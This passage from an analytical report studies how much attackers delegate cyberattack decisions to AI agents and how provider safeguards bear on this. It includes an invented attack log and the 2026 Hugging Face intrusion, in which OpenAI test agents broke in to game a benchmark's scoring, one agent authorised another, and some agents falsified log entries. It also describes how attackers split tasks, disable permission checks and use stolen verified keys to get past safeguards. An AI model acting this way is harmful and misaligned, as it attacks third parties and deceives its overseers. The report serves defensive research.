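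The victim's logs show which accounts the intruder used, what the intruder copied and when. They contain the effects of nearly every decision but rarely show whether a person or a model made it. Recognizing a familiar technique doesn't help to tell them apart, because people and models use the same ones. Some victims have no useful record. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models carried out three intrusions during tests and that the targets detected none of them.

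The table applies this to the ten decisions in the delegation profile. The middle column assumes that the sessions survived.

| Decision | Provider's logs | Attacker's files | Victim's logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Only if a prompt states it | Often, from prompts and notes | No |
| Target | Yes, unless the operator chose it elsewhere | Yes, if target lists survive | No |
| Moving from looking to attacking | Yes, if the agent asked or acted alone | Yes | When it happened, not who decided |
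| Technique | Yes | Yes | Which technique, not who chose it |
| Next step after failure | Yes | Yes | Sometimes a hint, from the speed of the response |
| Use of stolen access | Yes | Yes | Which accounts, not who chose them |
| Which data matter | Partly, because people may sort the data later | Partly, for the same reason | No |
| Taking data or doing damage | Yes, if the agent did it | Yes, if the agent did it | What happened, not who decided |
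| Terms put to the victim | Only if the operator discussed them with the agent | Sometimes, from drafts | The demand, not who set it |
| When to stop or hand over | Rarely | Sometimes | When activity stopped, not why |

### Five measures

Provider logs and recovered sessions allow an investigator to calculate five simple measures:

- **Human messages per 100 tool calls.** In the Mexican breach, 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands give about 20, if each command counts as one call.
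- **Longest run without a human message.** This is the longest stretch, in minutes and in tool calls, from a human message until the next one or until the agent stops to wait for a person.
- **Time taken to approve.** The clock starts when the agent makes a proposal and stops when a person answers it.
- **Share of proposals changed or refused.** The investigator divides the proposals that a person altered or rejected by all the proposals that a person answered.
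- **Share of decisions first stated by the human.** Of the ten decisions, this is the fraction of those that arose in which a person put the choice into words before the agent did.

Ordinary use provides a rough baseline for the length of a run. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* defines a turn as a sequence of agent activity bounded by human input. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Latent Space. A run of several hours is therefore unusual, though many programmers leave an agent working overnight for legitimate purposes.

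The same research found that as users gain experience, the rate at which they let Claude Code act without asking rises from about 20 per cent to more than 50 per cent. They also interrupt it more. New users interrupt in 5 per cent of turns and experienced ones in about 9 per cent, according to Anthropic's text as reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). An investigator who looked only at approvals would conclude that the experienced users had stopped paying attention, so a report should count interruptions too.

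### A worked log

In this invented log, an operator sends an agent after a freight company.

| Line | Time | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:00 | Operator | Asks for the customer records of any freight company worth robbing |
| 2 | 20:01 | Agent | Compares eleven companies (60 tool calls) |
| 3 | 20:25 | Agent | Settles on one of them without asking |
| 4 | 20:26 | Agent | Looks for a way in (45 tool calls) |
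| 5 | 20:50 | Agent | Proposes a way to break in and waits |
| 6 | 20:51 | Operator | Approves |
| 7 | 20:52 | Agent | Breaks in, changes course after two failures and uses stolen logins to enter other systems (130 tool calls) |
| 8 | 23:40 | Agent | Proposes to copy the customer database and waits |
| 9 | 23:42 | Operator | Approves |
| 10 | 23:43 | Agent | Copies the database (25 tool calls) |
| 11 | 00:10 | Agent | Proposes to delete the company's own copy and waits |
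| 12 | 00:24 | Operator | Refuses |

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages per 100 tool calls | 4 ÷ 260 × 100 | 1.5 |
| Longest run without a human message | 20:51 to 23:40 | 2 hours 49 minutes, or 130 tool calls |
| Time taken to approve | Lines 5 to 6 and 8 to 9 | 1 minute and 2 minutes (the refusal took 14) |
| Share of proposals changed or refused | 1 ÷ 3 | 33 per cent |
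| Share of decisions first stated by the human | 2 ÷ 8 | 25 per cent |

Eight of the ten decisions arose. The operator was the first to state two of them, the objective and which data mattered, and the agent was the first to state the other six, including the deletion.

After the opening instruction, the log records two choices that could easily have gone differently and would have changed who was harmed or how badly. The agent chose the victim in line 3, and in line 12 the operator decided not to destroy the company's data. The operator also approved serious acts in lines 6 and 9, but had little reason to refuse either after asking for a company's records.

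None of the five measures would lead an investigator to line 3, which involved no tool call, proposal or human message, so the investigator has to read the log to find it. Under the last measure, the deletion counts as the agent's idea, which is correct, but the operator made the decision. Knowing who spoke first is useful mainly for spotting decisions that a person made before the agent could influence them.

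The freight company's own logs would contain traces of lines 4, 7 and 10 at most. The agent chose the company before touching its systems, and the refusal produced no activity to log.

### Telling a decision from a rubber stamp

An operator who approves everything unread keeps formal authority, but in practice the agent decides. Approval times can reveal some of this. For example, an operator who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read 3,000 words of the agent's findings, so one who approves after a minute hasn't read them all.

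An approval given within seconds can still be a real decision if the operator has watched the agent work or decided beforehand to accept any way in. Slow approvals are even weaker evidence of who decided, because the operator may have been away from the keyboard. In the worked log, the operator could have spent the 14 minutes before the refusal thinking carefully or talking on the phone.

Refusals are better evidence of human judgment than approvals, since an operator who turns a proposal down has at least noticed what it was. A lack of refusals means little when there are few proposals. Someone who refuses one proposal in five, independently each time, will still approve five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The GTG-1002 operators stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign, so an unbroken run of approvals against one victim would be almost no evidence of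 how carefully they chose. Over 150 proposals across 30 victims, the same person would almost certainly refuse at least one.

A long, unbroken run of approvals wouldn't prove that the operator had stopped evaluating the agent's proposals. The proposals may all be sensible, or the operator may have written instructions that rule out bad ones. A high refusal rate can also be misleading if the operator rejects minor details such as file names but approves every break-in.

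The two measures are more useful together. If an operator takes a minute over every proposal, from a file name to a deletion, rubber-stamping is the likelier explanation. An operator who approves routine steps quickly but takes much longer over destructive ones is probably weighing them. The best sign that an operator is weighing a proposal is a reply that adds something the agent didn't supply, such as a different sum or a reason to avoid a particular victim. These are still inferences about what the operator was thinking, and we can't confirm them from a log.

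### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had an unusually full record of an attack, with more than 17,000 logged events, but still didn't know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company's analysts assumed the agent belonged to an outside attacker, could not identify the model, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

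Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own models, not an outside attacker's. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, and they had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August, OpenAI describes these as dangerous actions "that no human directed".

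The origin of the intrusion became clear only when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI staff to Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored elsewhere. By the time OpenAI passed these on, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found one of OpenAI's host names and the same outside storage account, according to OpenAI's technical report. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange as his favourite detail.

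Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims because it had both its own logs and something close to the attacker's files. Its later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions. Analysts rebuilt these actions from the agents' own logs, which they had retrieved from an outside server while fighting off the intrusion, and matched them with the company's platform logs.

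Those records were good evidence of autonomy. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that about two-thirds of the actions fell on a Saturday and Sunday, whereas the people behind GTG-1002 took weekends off. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the timeline's description of "thousands of small, automated decisions". Most of these were probably too small to count as operational decisions, and many led nowhere.

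The records did not show whether anyone had delegated the attack. A criminal who ordered it and a company that lost control of a test could have left the same traces. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that the agent ran every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The log does not show whether an operator ordered the dry runs or the agent chose them.

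OpenAI's transcripts supplied much of the missing information. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 700 agents took part in what Hugging Face had described as the work of one agent. Hugging Face believed that the agent was trying to get the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

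Counting approvals in a log can overstate human involvement, because one agent can approve another's actions. In one exchange in the transcripts, an agent had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. A second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as authorisation and continued. In a log, this looks like a proposal, a wait and a prompt approval, even though no human was involved.

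The weights of the first eight decisions add up to 17. On those decisions, the delegation index for this intrusion would be 82 per cent (56 ÷ 68) if OpenAI's test counts as the objective, and 100 per cent if the agents set their own objective. Some analysts quoted by ABC News take the first view, because people had assigned the models' goal. The other seven decisions score 4 because nobody was in a position to object. OpenAI says its monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but the monitoring wasn't running on these tests.

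But nobody at OpenAI had delegated those decisions, and the company had put controls in place to keep its agents away from outside systems. An attacker who asks for "any company worth robbing", by contrast, does delegate the choice of victim, even without thinking about it. The index measures only who decided, so it can be close to 100 per cent when no one delegated anything. To find out whether anyone did, an investigator needs separate evidence about the people who started the agents, which a victim will rarely have.

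### What the logs leave out

Even a complete session log omits decisions that the operator wrote into the scaffolding. One credential thief in Talos's collection had approved 121 command patterns in advance and written lengthy standing instructions for the agent. A log of that agent might show no human messages or approvals, although a person had decided a good deal beforehand. Talos recovered the instructions but no conversation, so it could see the rules but not how the operator behaved once the work began.

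Operators also read results and make decisions outside the logged sessions. In the OALABS case, Claude wrote a report on each successful break-in, with an estimate of what the stolen data were worth. The attacker eventually got a list of ways to profit, from extortion to selling access. The logs don't show which of them the attacker chose or whether the attacker made any money, so any decision to demand a ransom happened outside the sessions.

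When an attacker splits work between providers, each provider has only part of the record and may mistake another model's ideas for the operator's. The OALABS attacker used both Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and another attacker in Talos's collection switched models partway through. If a person pastes output from an OpenAI model into Claude, Anthropic sees it as a human message, which raises the measured share of decisions first stated by the human.

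Files can also be lost. The OALABS sessions survive only because the server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no provider has a log. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 this way for its own forensic analysis, partly to keep the login details in the logs from leaving its systems.

Investigators can't fully trust the surviving logs either. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked, the agents had falsified entries, always on a small scale. Comparing a transcript with the victim's logs is the obvious way to catch this.

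These gaps can bias an estimate of delegation in either direction. Stored instructions and offline reading hide human decisions, so they make an attack look more delegated than it was. Pasted output from another model hides the AI's part, which makes the attack look less delegated. Which error is larger varies by case, so an investigator should state which records were missing before giving any number.

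### Fields for a shared incident record

The registry of 487 agent incidents compiled by Kumar and colleagues already has some features that a shared record needs. Each entry has a permanent identifier, a source and a supporting quotation. The team also merged 115 duplicates among its 602 candidates, which is useful because a victim and a provider may describe the same attack without realising it. But the registry depends on public reports, and none of the 487 entries records which tools the agent had access to. Investigators would have to collect such facts while they still have the logs.

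To measure delegation, a shared record would need at least these fields:

| Field | What the investigator enters |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One permanent number per attack, with links to other parties' accounts |
| Records examined | Provider's, attacker's or victim's, the dates they cover and any known gaps |
| Decisions | A score from 0 to 4 for each of the ten, "unknown" or "did not arise" |
| Evidence | The type of record behind each score and how certain the investigator is |
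| Approvals | Whether a human or another agent gave each one, and how long it took |
| Prior instructions | What the operator had settled or permitted in advance, and when |
| Models and tools | Every model and provider involved, and what the agent could use |
| Measures | The five log-based measures, with the counts behind them |
| Authorisation | Whether anyone ordered the attack, or the agents exceeded their task |
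| Integrity | Whether a second record confirms the log |

Investigators need to distinguish "unknown" from "did not arise" because the index treats them differently. The authorisation field would prevent a case like Hugging Face's from being mistaken for a crime someone had delegated.

An investigator can fill in every field without publishing a prompt, which matters because attack logs contain a lot of other people's information. The OALABS logs contained an innocent developer's work, as well as the attacker's CV and home IP address. Logs of a theft may include the stolen records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, and a study of who made which decisions seldom needs names or customer files.

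Providers can already share measures without sharing conversations. Anthropic published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people, using what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis. Protecting privacy is harder when reporting a single attack, because the industry, country and date may be enough to identify the victim. A shared record could give only the industry and month, but that would make it harder to match two accounts of the same event.

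Outsiders cannot check scores if nothing else is published. An arrangement like the one at OpenAI would partly solve this problem. Wijk and colleagues worked at the company for a total of six days and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but the investigators could say whether anything important was missing. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation group that employs two of the three, had called for independent investigations of the causes of such incidents before these findings came out. On similar terms, a second coder could score an attack from the original logs without the logs leaving the provider.

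## What delegated decisions mean for safeguards on AI agents

A company that runs an AI model for its customers can use its records during an attack as well as after it. It can refuse a request, block an action or close an account. Delegation could make intervening harder, because operators who hand over decisions type less about what they want, or easier, because the model can refuse to make those decisions.

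### Whether delegation hides an attack or exposes it

Providers infer users' intent mostly from their prompts. Some of the attacker's prompts in the Mexican breach led Claude to refuse or ask questions. An attacker who types "recon this" and leaves the rest to the agent, as in the OALABS case, reveals little about their intent, since a security tester might type the same thing. Attacks can also be split into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002's framework did. An instance of Claude that checks whether a login works may have no information about whose login it is.

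No provider can stop a choice that an operator makes without the model. An operator who names a freight company and asks for its customer database could be working for that company. But if the operator asks the model to find any company worth robbing, the request reveals the crime, and the model can refuse to choose a victim.

Delegating more decisions also gives the model more chances to refuse. Suppose a model has an even chance of refusing each of four serious decisions: the objective, the target, the break-in and the theft of data. An operator who delegates one of them succeeds half the time, and one who delegates all four succeeds 6 per cent of the time. If the operator can try each decision up to five times, the success rate for all four rises to 88 per cent, but it falls to 34 per cent if the provider closes the account at the third refusal. Refusals are therefore much more effective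 when the provider counts them and acts on the count. Real figures would differ, because a false story that convinces a model once will probably convince it again.

Delegating a decision to an agent can both hide and expose the operator's intent, and which effect is stronger depends on the decision. Delegating the choice of target or the size of the ransom mostly exposes intent, because an agent can't pick the most profitable victim without knowing that the aim is profit, or set a ransom without reading accounts that plainly belong to someone else. Choosing a technique or the next step after a failure takes much less information and looks the same in an authorised test, so delegating those decisions mostly hides intent. Attackers usually delegate technique first, so hiding is probably the larger effect at present. Even when intent is exposed, the agent may not refuse. In 2025 Claude read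 the accounts of GTG-2002's victims and worked out how much to demand.

An attacker who splits an operation into harmless pieces gives up some of the benefit of delegation, because a model given only one piece can't decide how to combine them. A person or another model with the whole plan has to do that. If the attacker runs that other model privately, the provider sees only the pieces.

### Which safeguards touch which decisions

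The table assumes that a provider runs the model on its own servers.

| Safeguard | Decisions it mainly touches | Can an attacker switch it off? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | Any that the agent makes, if the harm is visible | No |
| Real-time blocking | Technique, and taking data or doing damage | No |
| Detection over whole sessions | Target, next step, use of stolen access | No, though the provider may see only part of the attack |
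| Verification of security professionals | Whether to break in, and how | No, though a thief can use a verified person's account |
| Limits on unattended running | None in particular | Yes, if the limit is in the user's own software |
| Approval steps | Whether to break in, use of stolen access, taking data | Usually |

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can remove every safeguard in the table except the model's refusals, and can weaken those by retraining the model.

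### Refusing, blocking and asking

Developers train models to refuse certain requests. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives stealing passwords as an example. Separate filters screen requests for signs of misuse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, these filters also block legitimate defensive work, so the company removes them for defenders it has approved.

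That arrangement gives a rough idea of how much the model's own refusals can block. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reports that, with the filters off, the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2 per cent of a set of high-risk requests that could serve attackers or defenders. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95 per cent. Refusals can therefore be very effective without any filter, at least when the risk is easy to recognise. The figures are less informative about attacks split into harmless-looking pieces. Refusals also hinder defenders, who may have good reasons to make every one of those requests.

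Blocking matters most for decisions that nobody can undo, because a review the next day comes too late. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which one of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Guru and colleagues report that safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models now block prohibited requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. But a single request contains little context, and a company backing up its own customer database may send the same command as a thief copying it.

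A model can also ask a question before it decides whether to comply. Anthropic's February 2026 study of ordinary use, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. If an agent asked who had authorised a break-in, the answer would restore some evidence of the operator's intent to the record. Attackers can lie, so the question is most useful when the provider can check the answer.

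### Detection over whole sessions

Someone might ask an agent to compare the revenues of several freight companies, then to check which of their systems can be reached from the internet, then to export a customer table from one of them. Each request could be innocent on its own, but far fewer innocent explanations fit all three together. A filter that judges requests one at a time would miss the suspicious sequence.

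Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing signals for long autonomous sequences and for points where the AI decides where to go next. These signals come close to detecting delegated decisions directly, which counting actions can't do. But they depend on linking requests together, and as of February, Anthropic couldn't reliably do that for agents that customers had built themselves, including those built by attackers who write their own scaffolding.

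Even a complete session may cover too little of a campaign. GTG-10007 saved its target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions between sessions, so a new session could begin in the middle of a campaign. Reviewing an account's whole history would help, unless the attacker is using someone else's account. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the attacker's activity was mixed with that of the keys' owners.

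### Controls that bind only honest users

Unit 42 found that the operator in the knaithe case turned off the permission checks in four AI coding tools. Those checks ran on the operator's own computer. The controls on the providers' servers stayed in place because the operator had no access to them.

Approval steps on a user's computer are meant to protect the user from the agent, for example by stopping it from deleting the wrong folder, but they don't protect other people from the user. Even if nobody could switch off an approval step, an attacker could simply approve the attack, as the GTG-1002 operators were willing to do. Approving each step would still take some of the attacker's attention. An operator with 30 victims and five approvals per victim would need 25 hours at ten minutes per approval, but only 25 minutes at ten seconds per approval.

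Training an agent to respect limits has a similar weakness. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a security model trained to stay "within the scope that researchers set". This leaves the choice of target to a person and should make an agent less likely to stray into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But if an attacker sets a victim's network as the scope, an agent that stays within it is doing what the attacker wants.

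A provider can limit how long agents run unattended in its own products, but the limit would do a poor job of separating attackers from honest users. In early January 2026, about one turn in a thousand in interactive Claude Code sessions lasted longer than 45 minutes. A 45-minute cap would have interrupted few honest turns, but it would have affected about 2 per cent of 20-turn sessions. GTG-1002's agent, which worked for one to six hours between reviews, would have reached the cap, but its operators could have told it to carry on. Knaithe's agent did its targeting analysis in minutes, so the cap would not have interrupted that work. The cap would also interrupt more honest work as users gave agents longer tasks, and the longest turns had nearly doubled in length in three months.

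Approval steps, stated scopes and time limits are still worth having because they prevent accidents, but they are weak safeguards against attackers. Anthropic argues that rules requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells an agent and so has an interest in less friction, but its argument is sound at least for misuse.

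### How much autonomy honest users give agents

The same study gives a baseline for ordinary use. The first two rows below come from Claude Code, and the others come from a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers built.

| Measure | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which new users let the agent act without manual approval | About 20% |
| The same, for users with about 750 sessions | Over 40% |
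| Tool calls with some human involvement, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, on highly complex tasks | 67% |
| Tool calls by agents with at least one apparent safeguard | 80% |
| Tool calls with an apparent human in the loop | 73% |
| Actions that appear irreversible | 0.8% |

Claude estimated the figures for tool calls from each call's context and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true shares with a human in the loop are probably lower. At least a quarter of the tool calls therefore probably had no human oversight, and most of this work was harmless.

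High autonomy is a sign of experience and difficult work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. An autonomy threshold set in August would have flagged many more of the same people by December. Agents have also become much more common. Anthropic reports in its later study of about 400,000 sessions that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

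Safeguards are especially hard to apply to security work because honest testers may look more like attackers than other users do. In the February study, one of the most autonomous groups of tool calls, with an autonomy score of 8.3 out of 10, involved simulated attacks to gain wider access and steal passwords. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest groups were tests.

The figure for irreversible actions is more encouraging. If only 0.8 per cent of actions are irreversible, a safeguard that applies extra checks to those would inconvenience honest users far less than one triggered by autonomy in general. Its designers would have to define "irreversible" by the effect on the victim, though, because copying a database changes nothing on the computer that holds it, and an automated rater could easily class the theft as harmless.

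### Why an autonomy ratio cannot be a trigger

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is malicious, and that a provider flags every session with a high autonomy ratio, measured in tool calls per human message. The flag catches 90 per cent of the malicious sessions and 10 per cent of the honest ones. All these numbers are invented. In ten million sessions, they work out as follows:

| | Malicious | Honest |
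|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 900 | 999,900 |

Only 900 of the 1,000,800 flagged sessions are malicious, or about 1 in 1,100. In general, if r is the share of sessions that are malicious, s the share of those that the flag catches and f the share of honest sessions it catches by mistake, then the malicious share of the flagged sessions is

rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f)

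In a sample of 400,000 sessions, the flag would pick out 36 malicious ones and almost 40,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing each for five minutes would take more than 3,300 hours. If the provider closed every flagged account automatically, it would lose a large part of its legitimate customers.

Ten per cent may also be too optimistic, because a flag for sessions without manual approval could catch 40 per cent of experienced users' honest sessions. In a population of such users, only about 1 flagged session in 4,400 would be malicious. For half of the flagged sessions to be malicious, the flag could catch no more than about 1 honest session in 11,100, which no measure of autonomy is likely to achieve.

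An autonomy ratio alone therefore can't justify blocking a session or closing an account, but it could help in combination with other signals. In the main example, the flag is nine times as common among malicious sessions as among honest ones, so it multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by nine. If the odds start at 1 to 9,999, the flag raises them only to 1 to 1,111. But if a filter for suspicious requests has already picked out a group in which one session in ten is malicious, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the flag makes them even.

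The gain is smaller if the filter mainly picks out security tests, many of which also run with little supervision. If half of the honest sessions in the group carry the flag, it multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by only 1.8, so the malicious share rises from 10 per cent of the group to 17 per cent of flagged sessions. That is enough to help decide which sessions a reviewer should read first, but hardly enough to justify closing an account.

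A provider should also not clear a suspicious session just because its autonomy ratio is low. The attacker in the Mexican breach supervised Claude closely and would probably have looked like a careful programmer. It is more useful to know which decisions the agent made than how autonomous it was. An agent that compares companies and picks one to break into deserves attention after a single tool call, even though one that tests code all night usually doesn't.

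### Verifying security professionals

Because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender, providers have begun to check who is asking. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to the programme. In its cybersecurity action plan, OpenAI says that stronger or more permissive tools require stricter vetting and monitoring. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and their intended defensive work, and OpenAI warns on the programme's help page that approval is not automatic.

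By August, OpenAI's Daybreak programme had two tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that Daybreak Blue offered GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters and Daybreak Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber for more advanced work. Many defenders had complained of high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, handles riskier requests that both attackers and defenders might make.

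Verification also makes detection easier, because it removes honest testers from the group that looks suspicious. Suppose that group contains nine honest sessions for every malicious one. If six of the nine come from verified users, one in four of the remaining sessions is malicious. A reviewer can then find the same number of attackers by reading 40 per cent as many sessions.

Account theft is the weak point, because verification applies to the account rather than to whoever is using it. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives an attacker cover as well as computing power, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Attackers used one key stolen during the ShinyHunters intrusions for about three weeks of further attacks. Some groups have also tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A verified account that gets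 fewer refusals is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so providers need to watch it more closely after approval.

### Whether attackers simply use another model

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether an AI system can be misused for a cyberattack depends on its developers' safeguards. This is broadly true of any single system, but an attacker refused by one provider may switch to another.

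The knaithe case is the best-documented example. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies. When the attempts continued, its systems flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes was linked to the campaign, before Unit 42 had shared any findings. The operator used a DeepSeek model to run the autonomous attacks, through a framework with no safety controls of its own. Unit 42 thinks the Western providers' controls probably led the operator to choose the most permissive model.

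That explanation is plausible but not certain. The operator barely tried Claude Code; the recovered history contains only ten short entries, mostly connection checks. A Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai might also have preferred DeepSeek for its price, its ability in Chinese or its easier access.

If refusals do push attackers to weaker models, they prevent only the additional harm that a stronger model would have enabled. For example, if an attacker would do $1 million of damage with the best model and $600,000 with a more permissive one, refusing prevents $400,000 of damage. In the knaithe case, there is no evidence that a stronger model would have succeeded, or that the DeepSeek model's weaknesses protected anyone. The agent's break-ins failed because of how the target systems were set up, and Unit 42 considers the margin of failure narrow.

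Displacement also prevents the provider from seeing what the attacker does next. OpenAI could see the requests it refused but not what the operator asked DeepSeek's model to do. Investigators learned about that only because the agent exposed its own files. A provider might therefore let a suspicious customer continue in order to keep watching, which could be reasonable during early exploration but is much harder to defend once the agent is about to steal data.

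Some attackers go to trouble to use the leading models, which they would have little reason to do if permissive models served them equally well. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and criminals trade in stolen keys for the leading models. In its September report, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. This may show that the safeguards work, though restricted access to Mythos or misuse that Anthropic missed could also explain it.

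Safeguards on the best models may only delay attackers. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, urged organisations to strengthen their defences while they could. If permissive models reach the same level a few months later, defenders can still use those months to repair systems that attackers would otherwise have reached first.

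### Where providers stood at the end of November 2026

OpenAI now combines several of these safeguards. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, lists training models to behave well, confining them during research, blocking misuse and monitoring what they do. OpenAI had already rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, with the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The rating therefore marks a threshold for what an operator could delegate, and OpenAI requires stronger safeguards once a model crosses it.

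*OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI would also limit its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers at first, because of concern that it could greatly increase attacks if attackers gained access to it.

On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful use. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as calling the classifiers "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reports the pause.

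News coverage partly confused the pause on releases with a second delay. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release, but Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the training delay. The pause on releases, unlike the training delay, is to last until the classifiers improve.

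Anthropic can see the decisions that attackers delegate to its models, but it says it doesn't yet detect misuse well enough to release more capable models to everyone. The pause therefore weakens any confident claim that delegation helps defenders by moving decisions to where a provider can act. It doesn't prove that Anthropic's filters fail against attackers' agents in particular, because misuse covers more than hacking.
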